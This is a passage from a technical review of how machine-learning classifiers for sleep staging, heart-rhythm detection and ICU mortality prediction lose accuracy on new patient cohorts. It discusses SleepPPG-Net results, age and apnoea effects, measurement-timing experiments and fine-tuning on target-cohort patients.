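SleepPPG-Net's performance dropped more at the lower end of the patient distribution, which the medians don't show. The upper quartile of patients' kappas fell from 0.81 in MESA to 0.74 in CFS, while the lower quartile fell twice as far, from 0.69 to 0.55. A quarter of CFS patients therefore had a kappa of 0.55 or less, which would matter more to a clinic than the median.

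The drop in score is more surprising because CFS patients are much younger than MESA patients. Kotzen and colleagues found lower scores in older patients within MESA. If that trend continued below 54, the youngest age in MESA, the age difference alone should have raised the score.

On these figures, raw signal looks much safer than hand-made features. Kotzen and colleagues give several reasons. Peak detectors make mistakes on noisy pulses and irregular rhythms, and the errors carry through to every measurement. The usual features describe general heart function and were not designed for sleep. A pulse-rate series also discards any information in the wave about breathing, blood pressure and blood vessel tension.

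The comparison has weaknesses. The feature model differs from SleepPPG-Net in both its input and its sequence network, and the team tuned it by hand, whereas the other two models each had 100 rounds of automatic tuning. CFS recordings also have half as many pulse values per second as MESA recordings, which makes the timing of each peak less exact. After further training on CFS patients, the feature and pulse-rate models reached 0.64 and 0.70, close to their MESA scores, so the measurements evidently still carried information about sleep in CFS, but the rules the models had learned on MESA no longer fitted them.

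### Which patients count as CFS

Two years later, the same group, Attia and colleagues, tested SleepPPG-Net on CFS again after removing the 61 patients under 18. They reported a median kappa of 0.72 on the remaining 259 patients, compared with 0.67 on all 320. Removing the children may explain the 0.05 difference.

Attia and colleagues also ran a new search for the network's settings and retrained it, and its score on the held-out MESA patients was 0.74 instead of 0.75. So the two CFS scores come from different sets of patients and different versions of the network.

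Removing the children doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. Their removal would raise the median most if all 61 had scored below the adult median. The adult median would then be the 130th-highest of the original 320 scores, or about the 59th percentile. Kotzen and colleagues report a 50th percentile of 0.67 and a 75th of 0.74. If scores are spread evenly between those two points, the 59th percentile is about 0.70. The remaining rise of about 0.02 would have to come from the retrained network. If some children scored well, the network would account for more of the rise.

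The pulse-rate model's results differed even more between the two papers. Kotzen and colleagues saw its score fall by 0.16, from 0.69 to 0.53, while Attia and colleagues saw it fall by only 0.02, from 0.65 to 0.63. The same uncertainty applies, since the patients, the peak-detection software and the training had all changed.

Both CFS scores are correct, but they apply to different uses. The score that includes children is relevant to a clinic that treats whole families, and the adult score is relevant to a device sold only to adults. Later papers used other versions of the cohort. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking PPG-based Sleep Staging*, tested on 730 CFS participants aged 6 to 88. *Combining scEEG and PPG for reliable sleep staging* (2026), which adds one EEG channel to the pulse signal, used 719. Four papers that report testing on CFS may therefore have used four different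 groups of people.

### Five outside cohorts

Attia and colleagues also ran the retrained SleepPPG-Net, without adaptation, on four cohorts besides CFS. ABC comes from a trial that compared weight-loss surgery with a breathing mask for sleep apnoea, and HomePAP comes from a trial of apnoea diagnosis and treatment at seven US sleep centres. SLEEPAI comes from a Tel Aviv sleep clinic where patients wore a pulse sensor on the wrist, and CAP is the Parma cohort. The table gives the median per-patient kappa.

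| Cohort | Patients | Who they are | SleepPPG-Net | Pulse-rate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESA, held out | 10% of the cohort | older US adults | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| CFS | 259 | adults from families with sleep apnoea | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| ABC | 49 | severe obesity and severe apnoea | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| HomePAP | 118 | probable moderate to severe apnoea | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| SLEEPAI | 38 | clinic patients with and without apnoea | 0.61 | 0.53 |
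| CAP | 63 | patients with various sleep disorders | 0.48 | 0.35 |

CFS was the mildest of the five tests. Testing on CFS alone would have shown a loss of 0.02, but the loss in CAP was 0.26.

The table also weakens the earlier case for raw signal. SleepPPG-Net, which uses the raw signal, beats the pulse-rate model in every cohort, usually by about 0.1, but both models' scores drop by an average of 0.12 across the five outside cohorts. The claim that SleepPPG-Net also transfers better rests mainly on the first CFS test.

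Merging sleep stages does not remove the loss in performance either. When Attia and colleagues scored SleepPPG-Net on the simpler task of separating wake from sleep, median kappa was 0.86 in MESA but 0.68 in ABC and 0.55 in CAP, larger drops than with four stages. Accuracy fell much less, from 93% to 89% in ABC and 85% in CAP. Some of the fall in kappa may only reflect a different share of wake in those cohorts.

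### What five cohorts suggest about a sixth

A clinic that is thinking of installing SleepPPG-Net wants to know its score on the clinic's own patients. The five results offer a rough forecast. Their mean is 0.62 and their standard deviation, s, is 0.09. A 95% prediction interval for one new cohort is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is 5 and t is 2.78. This value of t allows for estimating the spread from so few cohorts. The result is 0.62 ± 0.27, or about 0.35 to 0.90.

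This interval is much wider than the confidence interval for the mean, which runs from 0.51 to 0.73. The confidence interval describes the average over many cohorts, but a clinic has only one. Testing more patients in the same five cohorts would barely help. Individual kappas in CFS had an interquartile range of 0.19. If the spread is similar in the smallest cohort, which has 38 patients, its median would have a standard error of only about 0.03. Most of the 0.09 is therefore real variation between cohorts, and estimating it more precisely would require more cohorts.

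The interval's upper end of 0.90 is not believable. It is far above the human kappa of about 0.76, and the network reached only 0.74 on new patients from its source cohort. The upper end is this high only because the formula assumes a symmetrical, bell-shaped spread. The lower end deserves more attention, because if Attia and colleagues had tested only the four cohorts other than CAP, the same calculation would have given an interval of about 0.48 to 0.83, with CAP's 0.48 right at the lower limit.

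The formula also assumes that the cohorts are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand distinguishes one from another and that the sixth comes from the same pool as the first five. There are good reasons to doubt both parts. Even before testing, the classifier could be expected to do relatively well on CFS, because the same US reading centre scored CFS and MESA, and both studies used the same model of finger sensor. It could also be expected to do worse on a cohort of people with sleep disorders.

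The five cohorts also cover a narrow range of people and devices. Everyone in them spent a night in a sleep laboratory, and most were recruited because of sleep apnoea. Attia and colleagues note that people with atrial fibrillation or other irregular rhythms were missing or rare, and that nearly all the sensors were fingertip devices from one manufacturer. For healthy young people wearing a smartwatch at home, sleep might be easier to stage but the signal might be noisier, so it isn't clear whether the forecast would be too high or too low.

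### Repeating the test with other models

Zheng and colleagues trained six models on MESA and tested them on 730 CFS participants without adapting them. Accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.4% for a version of SleepPPG-Net and from 68.4% to 63.2% for a random forest using hand-crafted heart-rate features. The other four models lost between 3.6 and 4.2 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues evidently did not test the original SleepPPG-Net. They describe their version as having a recurrent part, which the original lacks, and it scored ten points lower on MESA than the network of Kotzen and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues trained all the neural networks under the same conditions to make the comparison fair. Between MESA and CFS, SleepPPG-Net lost 8 points of accuracy in Kotzen and colleagues' test, 2 in Attia and colleagues' test on adults only, and 3.7 in Zheng and colleagues' test. The size of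 the loss depends on the exact network and patients.

The six models ranked in the same order on CFS as on MESA. A developer who used the MESA scores to choose between them would have picked the best one for CFS, although the scores would have overestimated its performance there.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to improve the models with finer labels. They used a statistical model to estimate the second when each change of sleep stage occurred, and trained the networks on these second-by-second labels before the usual 30-second ones. SleepPPG-Net's accuracy rose by about six points on both cohorts, to 79.8% on MESA and 76.6% on CFS, but the gap between them was still more than three points.

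Sleep stagers that use other sensors show losses of a similar size, which are hard to interpret for the same reasons. *BCGNet* describes a network for a device that sits under the pillow. Its kappa was 0.766 in its own cohort and 0.736 and 0.697 in two outside cohorts. Its F1 scores, in the same order, were 0.817, 0.710 and 0.781. The network therefore did better in the first outside cohort by kappa, but better in the second by F1.

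*SleepStageNet* reports that the score of a model using five polysomnography channels fell by only 0.02, from 0.634 in cross-validation on the home cohort to 0.614 on an outside cohort of ten healthy people. Healthy people may well be easier to score than the patients in the training data. The outside score also came from ten models voting together, which often improves results, while the home score came from single models. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the model transfers well.

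### Heart-rhythm classifiers

ECG studies have larger external cohorts, and their scores are often very high. *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, a systematic review of work up to May 2026, found near-perfect results on carefully selected public data but more moderate results in larger real-world or externally validated cohorts.

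One of the largest tests of a model without adaptation is from October 2026. Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, trained a network on 67,432 ECGs from a single source to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. They then ran the fixed network on six outside cohorts with more than 1.25 million recordings. AUROC was between 0.960 and 0.999 in all of them.

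At a fixed decision threshold of 0.5, the network found 99% of atrial fibrillation cases in one cohort but only 58% in another, CODE-15. Its AUROC on CODE-15 was still 0.960, and its average predicted risk was 2.1%, very close to the true rate of 2.0%. A hospital that looked at either figure would have expected the network to detect cases well. Mishra and colleagues suspect that CODE-15's patients or labels differ from those in the training data.

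A different threshold could find more of the CODE-15 cases, but no single value suits every cohort. The threshold with the best F1 score was 0.345 in CODE-15 and 0.975 in MIT-BIH, a set of tape recordings from the 1970s. A new hospital would need to label some of its own recordings to find the right threshold.

The study cannot show how much the network's performance dropped on outside cohorts, because Mishra and colleagues used all the source recordings either to train the network or to choose its final version. That left no score on unseen source patients for comparison. The large number of recording windows can also make the results seem more certain than they are. One outside cohort supplied 173,630 ten-second windows, but they came from 105 patients, and the confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.929 to 0.987.

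Unlike the sleep studies, however, they trained their own network twice under nearly identical conditions. The AUROC of the two versions differed by up to 0.022 on MIT-BIH. Retraining alone can therefore change an outside score noticeably, which is another reason not to credit SleepPPG-Net's better CFS result entirely to the absence of children.

The choice of recordings matters here as much as it does for CFS. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework*, reported AUROC above 0.98 in every outside test of a fixed model, but they kept only segments with a normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation. Clinics also see patients with other irregular rhythms, which are easier than a normal rhythm to confuse with atrial fibrillation.

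*Multi-task deep learning for cardiac rhythm detection in wearable devices* (Torres-Soto and Ashley, 2020) reports a sensitivity of 0.98 using wrist pulse signals from 15 people going about their daily lives. However, this figure covers only windows of excellent signal quality, and just four of the 15 people had atrial fibrillation during the test.

Mishra and colleagues also had to exclude recordings. One database in their outside cohorts has 27,865 ECGs, of which 7,615 are labelled as atrial flutter and none as atrial fibrillation. This is implausible, because fibrillation is the more common of these two related rhythms. The network gave the flutter recordings a median fibrillation probability of 0.992, and under the original labels they produced 88% of its false alarms in that cohort. The team excluded 6,073 of them, partly because of the network's own predictions. AUROC hardly changed,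 but specificity must have improved a lot.

In heartbeat classification, unlike sleep staging, hand-made features worked better than the raw signal. In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models that label individual beats as normal or as one of three abnormal types. When they moved models between databases, a classifier with hand-made features had an average F1 of 0.811 over all beats, and a network on the raw signal had 0.459. The network was already weaker without a change of database. On new patients from MIT-BIH, its F1 averaged over the four beat types was 0.362, against 0.523 for the feature-based classifier. The 0.811 is less impressive than it looks, because a program that labelled every MIT-BIH test beat normal would score about 0.88.

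The amount of training data may explain the disagreement. SleepPPG-Net was trained on 1,850 whole nights, while MIT-BIH contains only 47 people, and a network that has to find its own features probably needs many different patients. On present evidence, a raw-signal model should be preferred because it scores better on the task at hand, not because raw signal is inherently safer in a new cohort.

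None of these comparisons shows why a score fell. MESA and CFS, for instance, differ in several ways. Neither Kotzen and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues trained a model on CFS patients alone, so there is also no score from a model trained on the target cohort to compare against. Zheng and colleagues suggest that technicians could rescore some of the CFS nights under the AASM rules, which would isolate the effect of the scoring manual, but they did not do this.

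## Which differences between cohorts cause the loss

Evidence on why scores fall in a new cohort comes from two kinds of study. Some compare patient groups to find which have low scores. Others change one factor, such as the ages of the training patients or the number of measurements in the record, and measure how much the score changes.

### Age, apnoea and sex

Attia and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression that predicts a patient's kappa from age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index and apnoea severity, measured as the number of times an hour that breathing stops or becomes shallow. The kappa scores came from SleepPPG-Net2, the version of the network trained on several cohorts. The patients came from MESA, CFS, ABC and HomePAP, which had all five variables. Each coefficient shows the effect of one variable with the others held constant. The model also allows groups of patients to differ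 in their average score. Attia and colleagues do not name the grouping, but cohort would be the natural choice.

Kappa fell with age (coefficient −0.216) and apnoea severity (−0.175), and was lower in men than in women (−0.205). Ethnicity made no significant difference, but MESA's training patients were ethnically mixed, so this result may not hold for a network trained on a less varied group.

The coefficients are standardised, so a patient one standard deviation older than another has a kappa 0.216 standard deviations lower. The quartiles for MESA and CFS suggest that kappa has a standard deviation of about 0.12 between patients, and the ages in the four cohorts suggest one of about 16 years for age. On those rough figures, ten more years of age lower kappa by about 0.016, and being male lowers it by about 0.025. These effects are real but much smaller than the differences between cohorts.

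Studies with other sensors found age effects of a similar size. *Sleep Staging from Electrocardiography and Respiration with Deep Learning* (2019) reports a five-stage kappa of 0.622 for adults under 40, 0.598 for those aged 40 to 59 and 0.576 for those 60 and over. *An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging* reports that its EEG classifier's accuracy has a correlation of −0.128 with age and −0.29 with apnoea severity. Squared, these correlations mean that age accounts for under 2% of the variation in accuracy between patients and apnoea severity for about 8%.

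The sex effect is less consistent. Among the 204 held-out MESA patients, Kotzen and colleagues had earlier found lower scores with age, severe apnoea, high blood pressure and beta blockers, but no difference by sex, race or diabetes. The disagreement about sex is most likely due to sample size. With about 95 men and 109 women, a true gap of 0.205 standard deviations would reach significance only about three times in ten. The later regression had roughly 630 patients, if it included only the held-out tenth of MESA, and would detect the same gap about seven times in ten. These estimates assume that the coefficient compares men directly with women. If Attia and colleagues also standardised the sex variable, the gap would be about twice as large, and 204 patients should usually have been enough to show it.

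The methods also differ, but the differences don't easily explain the result. Kotzen and colleagues looked at one variable at a time. Apnoea is more common in men, so ignoring it should make the gap between men and women look larger. The regression included interactions between variables, so its coefficient for sex may describe a patient with average values of everything else rather than the average gap across all patients. The regression also covered younger and sicker people than MESA, and men may do worse in that group.

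Other studies cast doubt on a large sex effect. The classifier that uses ECG and breathing had a kappa of 0.594 in men and 0.602 in women, a difference that was statistically significant only because the test set contained very many epochs, and epochs from one person resemble each other. The EEG tool showed no significant difference between men and women (p = 0.10).

Some of the gap may come from the labels rather than the pulse. Women's slow waves are taller on average than men's. *Is it time to revisit the scoring of slow wave (N3) sleep?* argues that the minimum wave height for scoring deep sleep, which is based mainly on data from men, may create artificial age trends in women compared with men. A model could then agree with technicians' labels more often for one sex even if it detected sleep stages equally well in both.

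### A disorder that changes REM sleep

Disease can have a much larger effect than age or sex. CAP includes 16 patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which the muscles do not relax normally during REM sleep and people act out their dreams. Attia and colleagues found that SleepPPG-Net2 labelled 44% of these patients' REM sleep as wake, compared with under 3% of REM sleep in every other cohort.

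One suggested cause is that the disorder comes with abnormalities of the autonomic nervous system, which alter the pulse. Movement is another possible cause, because it disturbs the pulse signal and happens mostly when people are awake. Telling the two apart would require a movement sensor, or a comparison of REM epochs with and without movement in the same patients.

This error explains little of the loss in CAP. REM sleep takes up about 12% of the night in the larger cohorts. At that share, mislabelling 44% of it would lower accuracy by about 5 points in each of the 16 patients, or a little over 1 point across all 63. SleepPPG-Net2's accuracy was 84% in MESA and 67% in CAP, a gap of 17 points. The disorder may cause other errors, but most of the gap must come from the other patients or from something the whole cohort shares.

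### Why the younger cohort scores lower

The median age in CFS is 26 years below that in MESA, so the regression slope predicts a kappa about 0.04 higher in CFS. In the unadapted tests, kappa was instead 0.08 lower with the children included and 0.02 lower without them, so average age can't explain the fall.

The CFS recordings are not unusually hard to stage either. In *U-Sleep's resilience to AASM guidelines*, Fiorillo, Monachino and colleagues (2023) trained an existing network called U-Sleep on brain and eye signals from 12 public studies, including MESA and CFS. On new patients, its average F1 score was 76.6% in CFS and 72.7% in MESA. The higher score in CFS is what one would expect from the patients' ages, even though technicians probably scored the two cohorts with different manuals. SleepPPG-Net, which uses the pulse, nearly matched its MESA score in CFS after further training on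 CFS patients, so the CFS pulse recordings also contain the information it needs.

Removing the children from CFS would raise its median by about 0.03 at most, but they may well be harder to stage for a network trained on older adults. *Automatic sleep staging for the young and the old* (Baumert, Hartmann and Phan, 2023) reports that deep sleep makes up 32% of children's sleep and 14% of adults'. Attia and colleagues fitted their slope to adults only, so extending it to younger ages would be a mistake. After further training on patients of all ages at a Bern hospital, U-Sleep's scores for that hospital's patients rise and then fall with age instead of following a straight line.

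| Age | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | 74.9% |
| 4–12 | 75.0% |
| 13–18 | 82.7% |
| 19–39 | 80.8% |
| 40–59 | 80.4% |
| 60–69 | 75.7% |
| 70 and over | 75.2% |

*SLEEPYLAND* models the effect of age on performance as a smooth curve, because a straight line through ages like these would hide the low scores of young children. It also estimates how the spread of scores changes with age.

Part of the difficulty with very young children remains even when the training data match their age. In *Influence of Channel Selection and Subject's Age on the Performance*, each EEG model was trained and tested on one of 19 age groups, from infants to people of 18 and over. Infants had the lowest scores in both networks tested, and one network's scores levelled off after the age of five. Tripathi (2026) notes that human scoring is also less consistent in infants and toddlers. *Deep Learning for Pediatric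 Sleep Staging From Photoplethysmography* (2025), which uses the pulse signal, reports a three-stage kappa at an outside clinic of 0.72 for children over five and 0.64 for those under five. Its training data covered ages 5 to 10, so the younger group was outside the training range as well as harder to classify.

The demographic data that Kotzen and colleagues fed into the network along with the pulse may also contribute to the loss. If these data include age, the network learned to use it only from ages of 54 and over, so its training did not determine how it responds to an age of 12 or 25. Running the fixed network on CFS with every patient's age set to 68 would test this without retraining. Neither Kotzen and colleagues nor Attia and colleagues report such a test.

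The scoring manual might also matter. Zheng and colleagues raised scores by changing only the training labels, but they did not compare the two manuals. The five outside cohorts in Attia and colleagues' study allow only a crude comparison, because they differ in sensor and sampling rate as well as manual. The table lists these differences alongside the fall in SleepPPG-Net's median kappa from 0.74 on MESA.

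| Cohort | Fall in kappa | Scoring manual | Pulse sensor | Values per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS, adults | 0.02 | Rechtschaffen and Kales | same finger model as MESA | 128 |
| ABC | 0.07 | AASM | same finger model as MESA | 256 |
| HomePAP | 0.11 | AASM, by implication | varied between seven sites | 25–256 |
| SLEEPAI | 0.13 | AASM | worn on the wrist | 75 |
| CAP | 0.26 | Rechtschaffen and Kales | unknown | 128 |

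The manual does not predict the size of the loss, since the two cohorts that used the older manual had the smallest and largest losses. Sampling rate does not predict it either, since CFS and CAP have the same rate but different losses.

The sensor fits the results better, since the two cohorts recorded with MESA's sensor had the two smallest falls in score. One of them, ABC, did so even though its patients have severe apnoea, which should have lowered its scores. However, two cohorts picked at random would have the two smallest falls one time in ten, and the sensor also varies with other differences, such as the country and the type of clinic. The table is a reason to test the sensor by recording the same patients with two devices on the same night, but it is only weak evidence that the sensor causes the loss.

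### Changing the ages in the training data

Training-mix experiments partly avoid this problem by keeping the test patients fixed and varying the training set. Baumert and colleagues did this with XSleepNet2, a network that stages sleep from one brain channel and one eye channel. They pooled 7,777 nights from six studies and split them into children aged 4.5 to 10 (1,232 nights), adults aged 16 to 74 (3,757) and older adults aged 75 to 96 (2,788). They trained one model on each group and a fourth on all three groups, always testing on people who were not in the training data. The table gives each model's accuracy at classifying sleep into five stages.

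| Training data | Tested on children | Tested on older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Same age group | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| Adults aged 16–74 | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| All three groups | 87.5% | 88.1% |

The adult-trained model lost 10 points on children, although it had three times as much training data as the child-trained one. Adding children to the training data recovered nearly all of the loss. The choice of training data hardly mattered for older adults. A second network, DeepSleepNet, showed a similar pattern.

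The adult-trained model's errors on children were mostly systematic. It recognised only 71% of their wake epochs, while the other models recognised over 90%. It therefore understated the time children spent awake after first falling asleep by a median of 33%. It also placed the first REM sleep too early, with a median error of −72%, and overstated the share of REM sleep by 35%. A doctor who relied on these numbers would wrongly conclude that a child had short, unbroken sleep cycles. Child-trained models had median errors under 4% on all three measures.

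In this experiment, the source study changed along with the age group. Of the 1,232 children, 1,214 came from the Childhood Adenotonsillectomy Trial (CHAT), which tested surgery for sleep apnoea, and none of the adults did. The child-trained model was therefore tested on the study it was trained on, while the adult-trained model was tested on a new study as well as a new age group. By contrast, 84% of the older adults came from MESA, CFS or a study of older men that also supplied adult training data. The 10-point loss on children, compared with almost none on older adults, could therefore be partly due to the change of study.

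Another experiment by Fiorillo and colleagues helps to judge how large that part is. They trained U-Sleep on 8,884 recordings from the Bern hospital, whose patients were aged 0 to 91 and had the full range of sleep disorders, and tested it on the public studies. Its F1 score on CHAT was 72.9%, 9 points below the 82.1% of the model trained on CHAT and the other public studies, even though the Bern training data included children. The average loss over all the public studies was 6.6 points, and the largest was 12.9, in a small study of sleep medication.

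CHAT's loss is thus only a little above the average, which suggests that much of the 10-point loss Baumert and colleagues reported would have appeared with any new study. The comparison is loose because the networks and scores differ. Bern's patients are also mostly adults, with an average age of 48, so the model may have had too few children to learn from.

Fiorillo and colleagues concluded more broadly from the same test that differences between sleep centres matter more than differences between patients within one centre. The variety in Bern's data was not enough, though they had expected it to be. Hospitals differ in equipment and in how their staff apply the scoring rules, and data from a single hospital don't capture these differences, however many patients it treats.

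They also tested whether a model needs information about a patient's age. They took U-Sleep, trained on the public studies, and trained it further on Bern patients in three ways. The first used patients of all ages and no age information. The second trained a separate model for each age group, with either seven groups or two (children up to 12, and everyone older). The third used all patients but gave the model the age group as an extra input, which adjusted the scaling inside the network. The single model without age information had the highest average F1 score, 77.9%, compared with 76.8% to 77.6% for the alternatives. None of the alternatives was significantly better in any age group.

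This is compatible with Baumert and colleagues' result. A model for children needs children in its training data, but it doesn't need their ages, probably because brain waves already reveal roughly how old a person is. Splitting the data by age also gives each model less training data. One of Fiorillo and colleagues' results agrees with the XSleepNet2 experiment. A model trained only on adults seemed to recognise small children's REM sleep less accurately.

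It is less clear that these results carry over to the pulse. Zheng and colleagues found that, in steady sleep, sleep stage accounted for 44% of the variation in EEG features but only 7% in PPG features. There may therefore be more room for age to help with PPG, and Fiorillo and colleagues allow that age could still be useful to a weaker model or one with fewer channels. Nobody seems to have run a training-mix experiment on pulse recordings from a single study, although CFS covers a range of ages and would permit a small one.

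### When and how often staff take measurements

Intensive-care cohorts also differ in when and how often staff take measurements. A pulse sensor in a sleep study records at a fixed rate all night, but nurses and doctors decide when to take many of the measurements in intensive care. They tend to test a patient more often when they are worried, so the pattern of measurements is informative, but it also reflects habits and protocols that vary between hospitals.

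Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, separated the two kinds of information. The task was to predict, 48 hours after admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. Pike built five sets of inputs, each containing everything in the one before:

- **R0** has ten inputs, including the latest values of six vital signs or tests.
- **R1** adds other latest values, for about 40 inputs in all. It is a snapshot of the patient at 48 hours.
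- **R2** adds summaries of how the values changed over the 48 hours, such as trends and variability, for about 325 inputs.
- **R3** adds observation patterns, meaning how often and when staff took each measurement, for about 500 inputs.
- **R4** adds further summaries of both kinds, for about 900 inputs.

The training data were 7,762 patients from MIMIC, a database from one Boston hospital. Pike tested the fixed models on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital and on 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals in the eICU database. The main measure was log loss, which is the average over patients of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the patient's actual outcome. Lower is better. In eICU, where 12.3% of the patients died, a model that gave everyone a 12.3% risk would have a log loss of 0.373.

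| Inputs | AUROC, same hospital later | AUROC, eICU | Log loss, same hospital later | Log loss, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, snapshot | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.298 | 0.309 |
| R2, with trajectories | 0.870 | 0.819 | 0.284 | 0.294 |
| R3, with observation patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.279 | 0.295 |

Trajectories helped by almost the same amount at the original hospital and in eICU. Observation patterns lowered log loss by 0.0056 at the original hospital but gave no clear benefit in eICU, where log loss rose by 0.0011 (confidence interval −0.0009 to +0.0036). When Pike weighted hospitals equally instead of patients, observation patterns made predictions slightly worse, by 0.0034. They helped in 48% of the hospitals, while trajectories helped in 76%.

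Observation patterns account for a small part of the AUROC lost when a model moves to another hospital. AUROC fell by 0.058 when the model used them and by 0.051 when it didn't. The snapshot model, which uses neither observation patterns nor trajectories, also lost 0.058. Most of the fall must come from other differences between the hospitals. Some of it may come from differences in how much patients vary in risk, which affects AUROC.

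When Pike trained models on some eICU hospitals and tested them on others, adding observation patterns lowered log loss by 0.0040. So the timing of measurements helps predict a patient's risk in those hospitals too, but its relation to risk is somewhat different from the one in Boston. This difference, rather than a lack of information in the patterns, explains why they failed in eICU.

To see how this could happen, Pike deleted measurements from the records at random, recalculated all the inputs and reran the models without retraining. This thinning imitates a hospital that measures less often. The next table shows the effect of adding observation patterns to trajectories for models trained on eICU records. Negative numbers mean the patterns helped.

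| Records at test time | Trained on complete records | Retrained on equally thinned records |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.0040 | – |
| Half of measurements kept | −0.0007 | −0.0038 |
| A quarter kept | +0.0050 | −0.0041 |
| Last 12 hours missing | +0.0180 | – |

Thinning the records made a useful set of inputs harmful, and retraining on thinned records restored the benefit. The harm therefore came from the mismatch between training and use, not from the shortage of measurements. However, retraining on quarter-full records raised log loss on complete records by 0.018. A hospital whose monitoring varies from ward to ward would have trouble choosing between the original and retrained models.

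Pike also varied the timing of measurements while keeping their number the same. In one test, the Boston-trained models were given about a quarter of each eICU patient's measurements, chosen either at random or to spread across the 48 hours. Spreading them out lowered log loss by 0.043 for the model with observation patterns and by 0.007 for the one with trajectories. In another, deleting the last 12 hours of measurements raised log loss more than deleting the same number at random, by 0.032 with observation patterns and by 0.007 without them. These effects are large compared with the snapshot model's whole advantage over a constant guess, which is 0.064.

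The timing experiments do not isolate timing perfectly, because changing which measurements are used also changes the information the model gets about the patient's body. The thinning is also artificial, because it deletes measurements at random, regardless of how sick the patient is, whereas real staff skip measurements on patients who seem stable. Pike cites two other studies from 2026 that reached similar results, one on deaths from sepsis and one on acute kidney injury, which makes it less likely that the finding depends on this one task.

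Transfer in the opposite direction worked better. Models trained on eICU's many hospitals kept the benefit of observation patterns when Pike tested them on the Boston patients, even with the training data cut to 7,762 people to match the original experiment. Pike suggests that variety in measurement habits matters more than the number of patients, which agrees with Fiorillo and colleagues' findings for sleep centres. However, eICU also differs from MIMIC in its patients and in how it defines some variables, and the effects of these differences cannot be separated from the effect of the number of hospitals in this experiment.

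## Transfer learning with patients from the new cohort

Cohorts usually differ in several ways at once, and a clinic can rarely find out which difference lowers a classifier's score. With transfer learning, the clinic doesn't need to know, because it labels some of its own recordings and trains the existing model further on them, so the model adjusts to the patients, the sensor and the technicians together. Many papers call this fine-tuning.

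### How the further training works

Training changes each weight in a network by many small steps:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A network trained from scratch starts at random weights and needs large steps and long training. In transfer learning, it starts from the source weights, which already work fairly well, so researchers lower the learning rate to take smaller steps and stop training early. Otherwise the network loses what it learned from the large source cohort and fits the peculiarities of a few new patients. Kotzen and colleagues trained SleepPPG-Net from scratch with 30 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00025, and used 5 passes at 0.0001 for transfer learning.

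Researchers also choose which layers to adapt. *Towards More Accurate Automatic Sleep Staging via Deep Transfer Learning* (2019) compares four choices for two networks that stage sleep mainly from brain and eye signals. The team trained both networks on 200 people from a Montreal archive and adapted them to three cohorts of 12 to 22 people. They adapted the whole network, only the output layer, the output layer and the layers that read single windows, or the output layer and the layers that combine windows. The network that reads the signal's frequency content usually needed changes below the output layer. The network that reads the raw signal often did as well with only the output layer changed, provided the source and target signals were of the same kind. The choice is best treated as a setting to tune. Radha, Fonseca and colleagues adapted only a small part of the weights when moving from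 ECG to pulse signals in *A deep transfer learning approach for wearable sleep stage classification with photoplethysmography* (2021). Kotzen and colleagues mention no frozen layers, so presumably all of SleepPPG-Net's weights could change.

The test then uses other patients from the target cohort, so all recordings of one person have to stay on the same side of the split. One of the small cohorts in *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) has 58 sessions from only 15 people, and the researchers split it by participant.

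### The CFS experiment

Kotzen and colleagues fine-tuned each of their three MESA models on 240 CFS patients and tested it on the other 80, repeating this four times so that each patient was in the test set once. The table gives the median per-patient kappa on all 320 patients, with median accuracy in brackets.

| Model | CFS, unadapted | CFS, adapted | Gain in kappa | Held-out MESA patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
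| Feature model | 0.47 (63%) | 0.64 (76%) | 0.17 | 0.66 (78%) |
| Pulse-rate model | 0.53 (69%) | 0.70 (79%) | 0.17 | 0.69 (80%) |
| SleepPPG-Net | 0.67 (76%) | 0.74 (82%) | 0.07 | 0.75 (84%) |

The two weaker models improved most because their scores had dropped most on the new cohort. SleepPPG-Net's lead over the pulse-rate model shrank from 0.14 to 0.04. A clinic with 240 labelled nights could get a better score by adapting the simple pulse-rate model (0.70) than by using SleepPPG-Net unchanged (0.67).

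Adaptation helped most where SleepPPG-Net had done badly. The lower quartile of patients' kappas rose from 0.55 to 0.66, and the upper quartile from 0.74 to 0.79.

Kotzen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with smaller random subsets of the adaptation patients and averaged the results.

| CFS patients used for adaptation | Median kappa | Lower and upper quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.55–0.74 |
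| 10 | 0.68 | 0.56–0.75 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.63–0.79 |
| 120 | 0.73 | 0.64–0.78 |
| 240 | 0.74 | 0.66–0.79 |

They recommend adapting with at least 120 patients. The curve flattens without a threshold at that number, and the second 120 patients add only 0.01. Adapting with 50 patients achieves 0.04 of the total gain of 0.07, and 0.08 of the 0.11 gain in the lower quartile. A clinic concerned mainly about its worst-served patients might reasonably stop at 50.

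The number would probably be different elsewhere, because it depends on how much the new cohort differs from the old one. In CFS, the network partly had to learn how children sleep, and a random ten CFS patients include only about two children. Adaptation had less to add for adults, since Attia and colleagues' retrained version of the network had a kappa of 0.72 on the CFS adults without it.

Studies that use brain signals have needed fewer patients. *RobustSleepNet* (2021) describes a network that accepts any set of polysomnography channels. The researchers trained it on seven cohorts and then adapted it to an eighth. When adapted on 10 to 40 nights, it matched a network trained on most of the target cohort, except in MESA and SHHS, the two largest. But adapting it on only the first few nights lowered its score in three of the eight cohorts.

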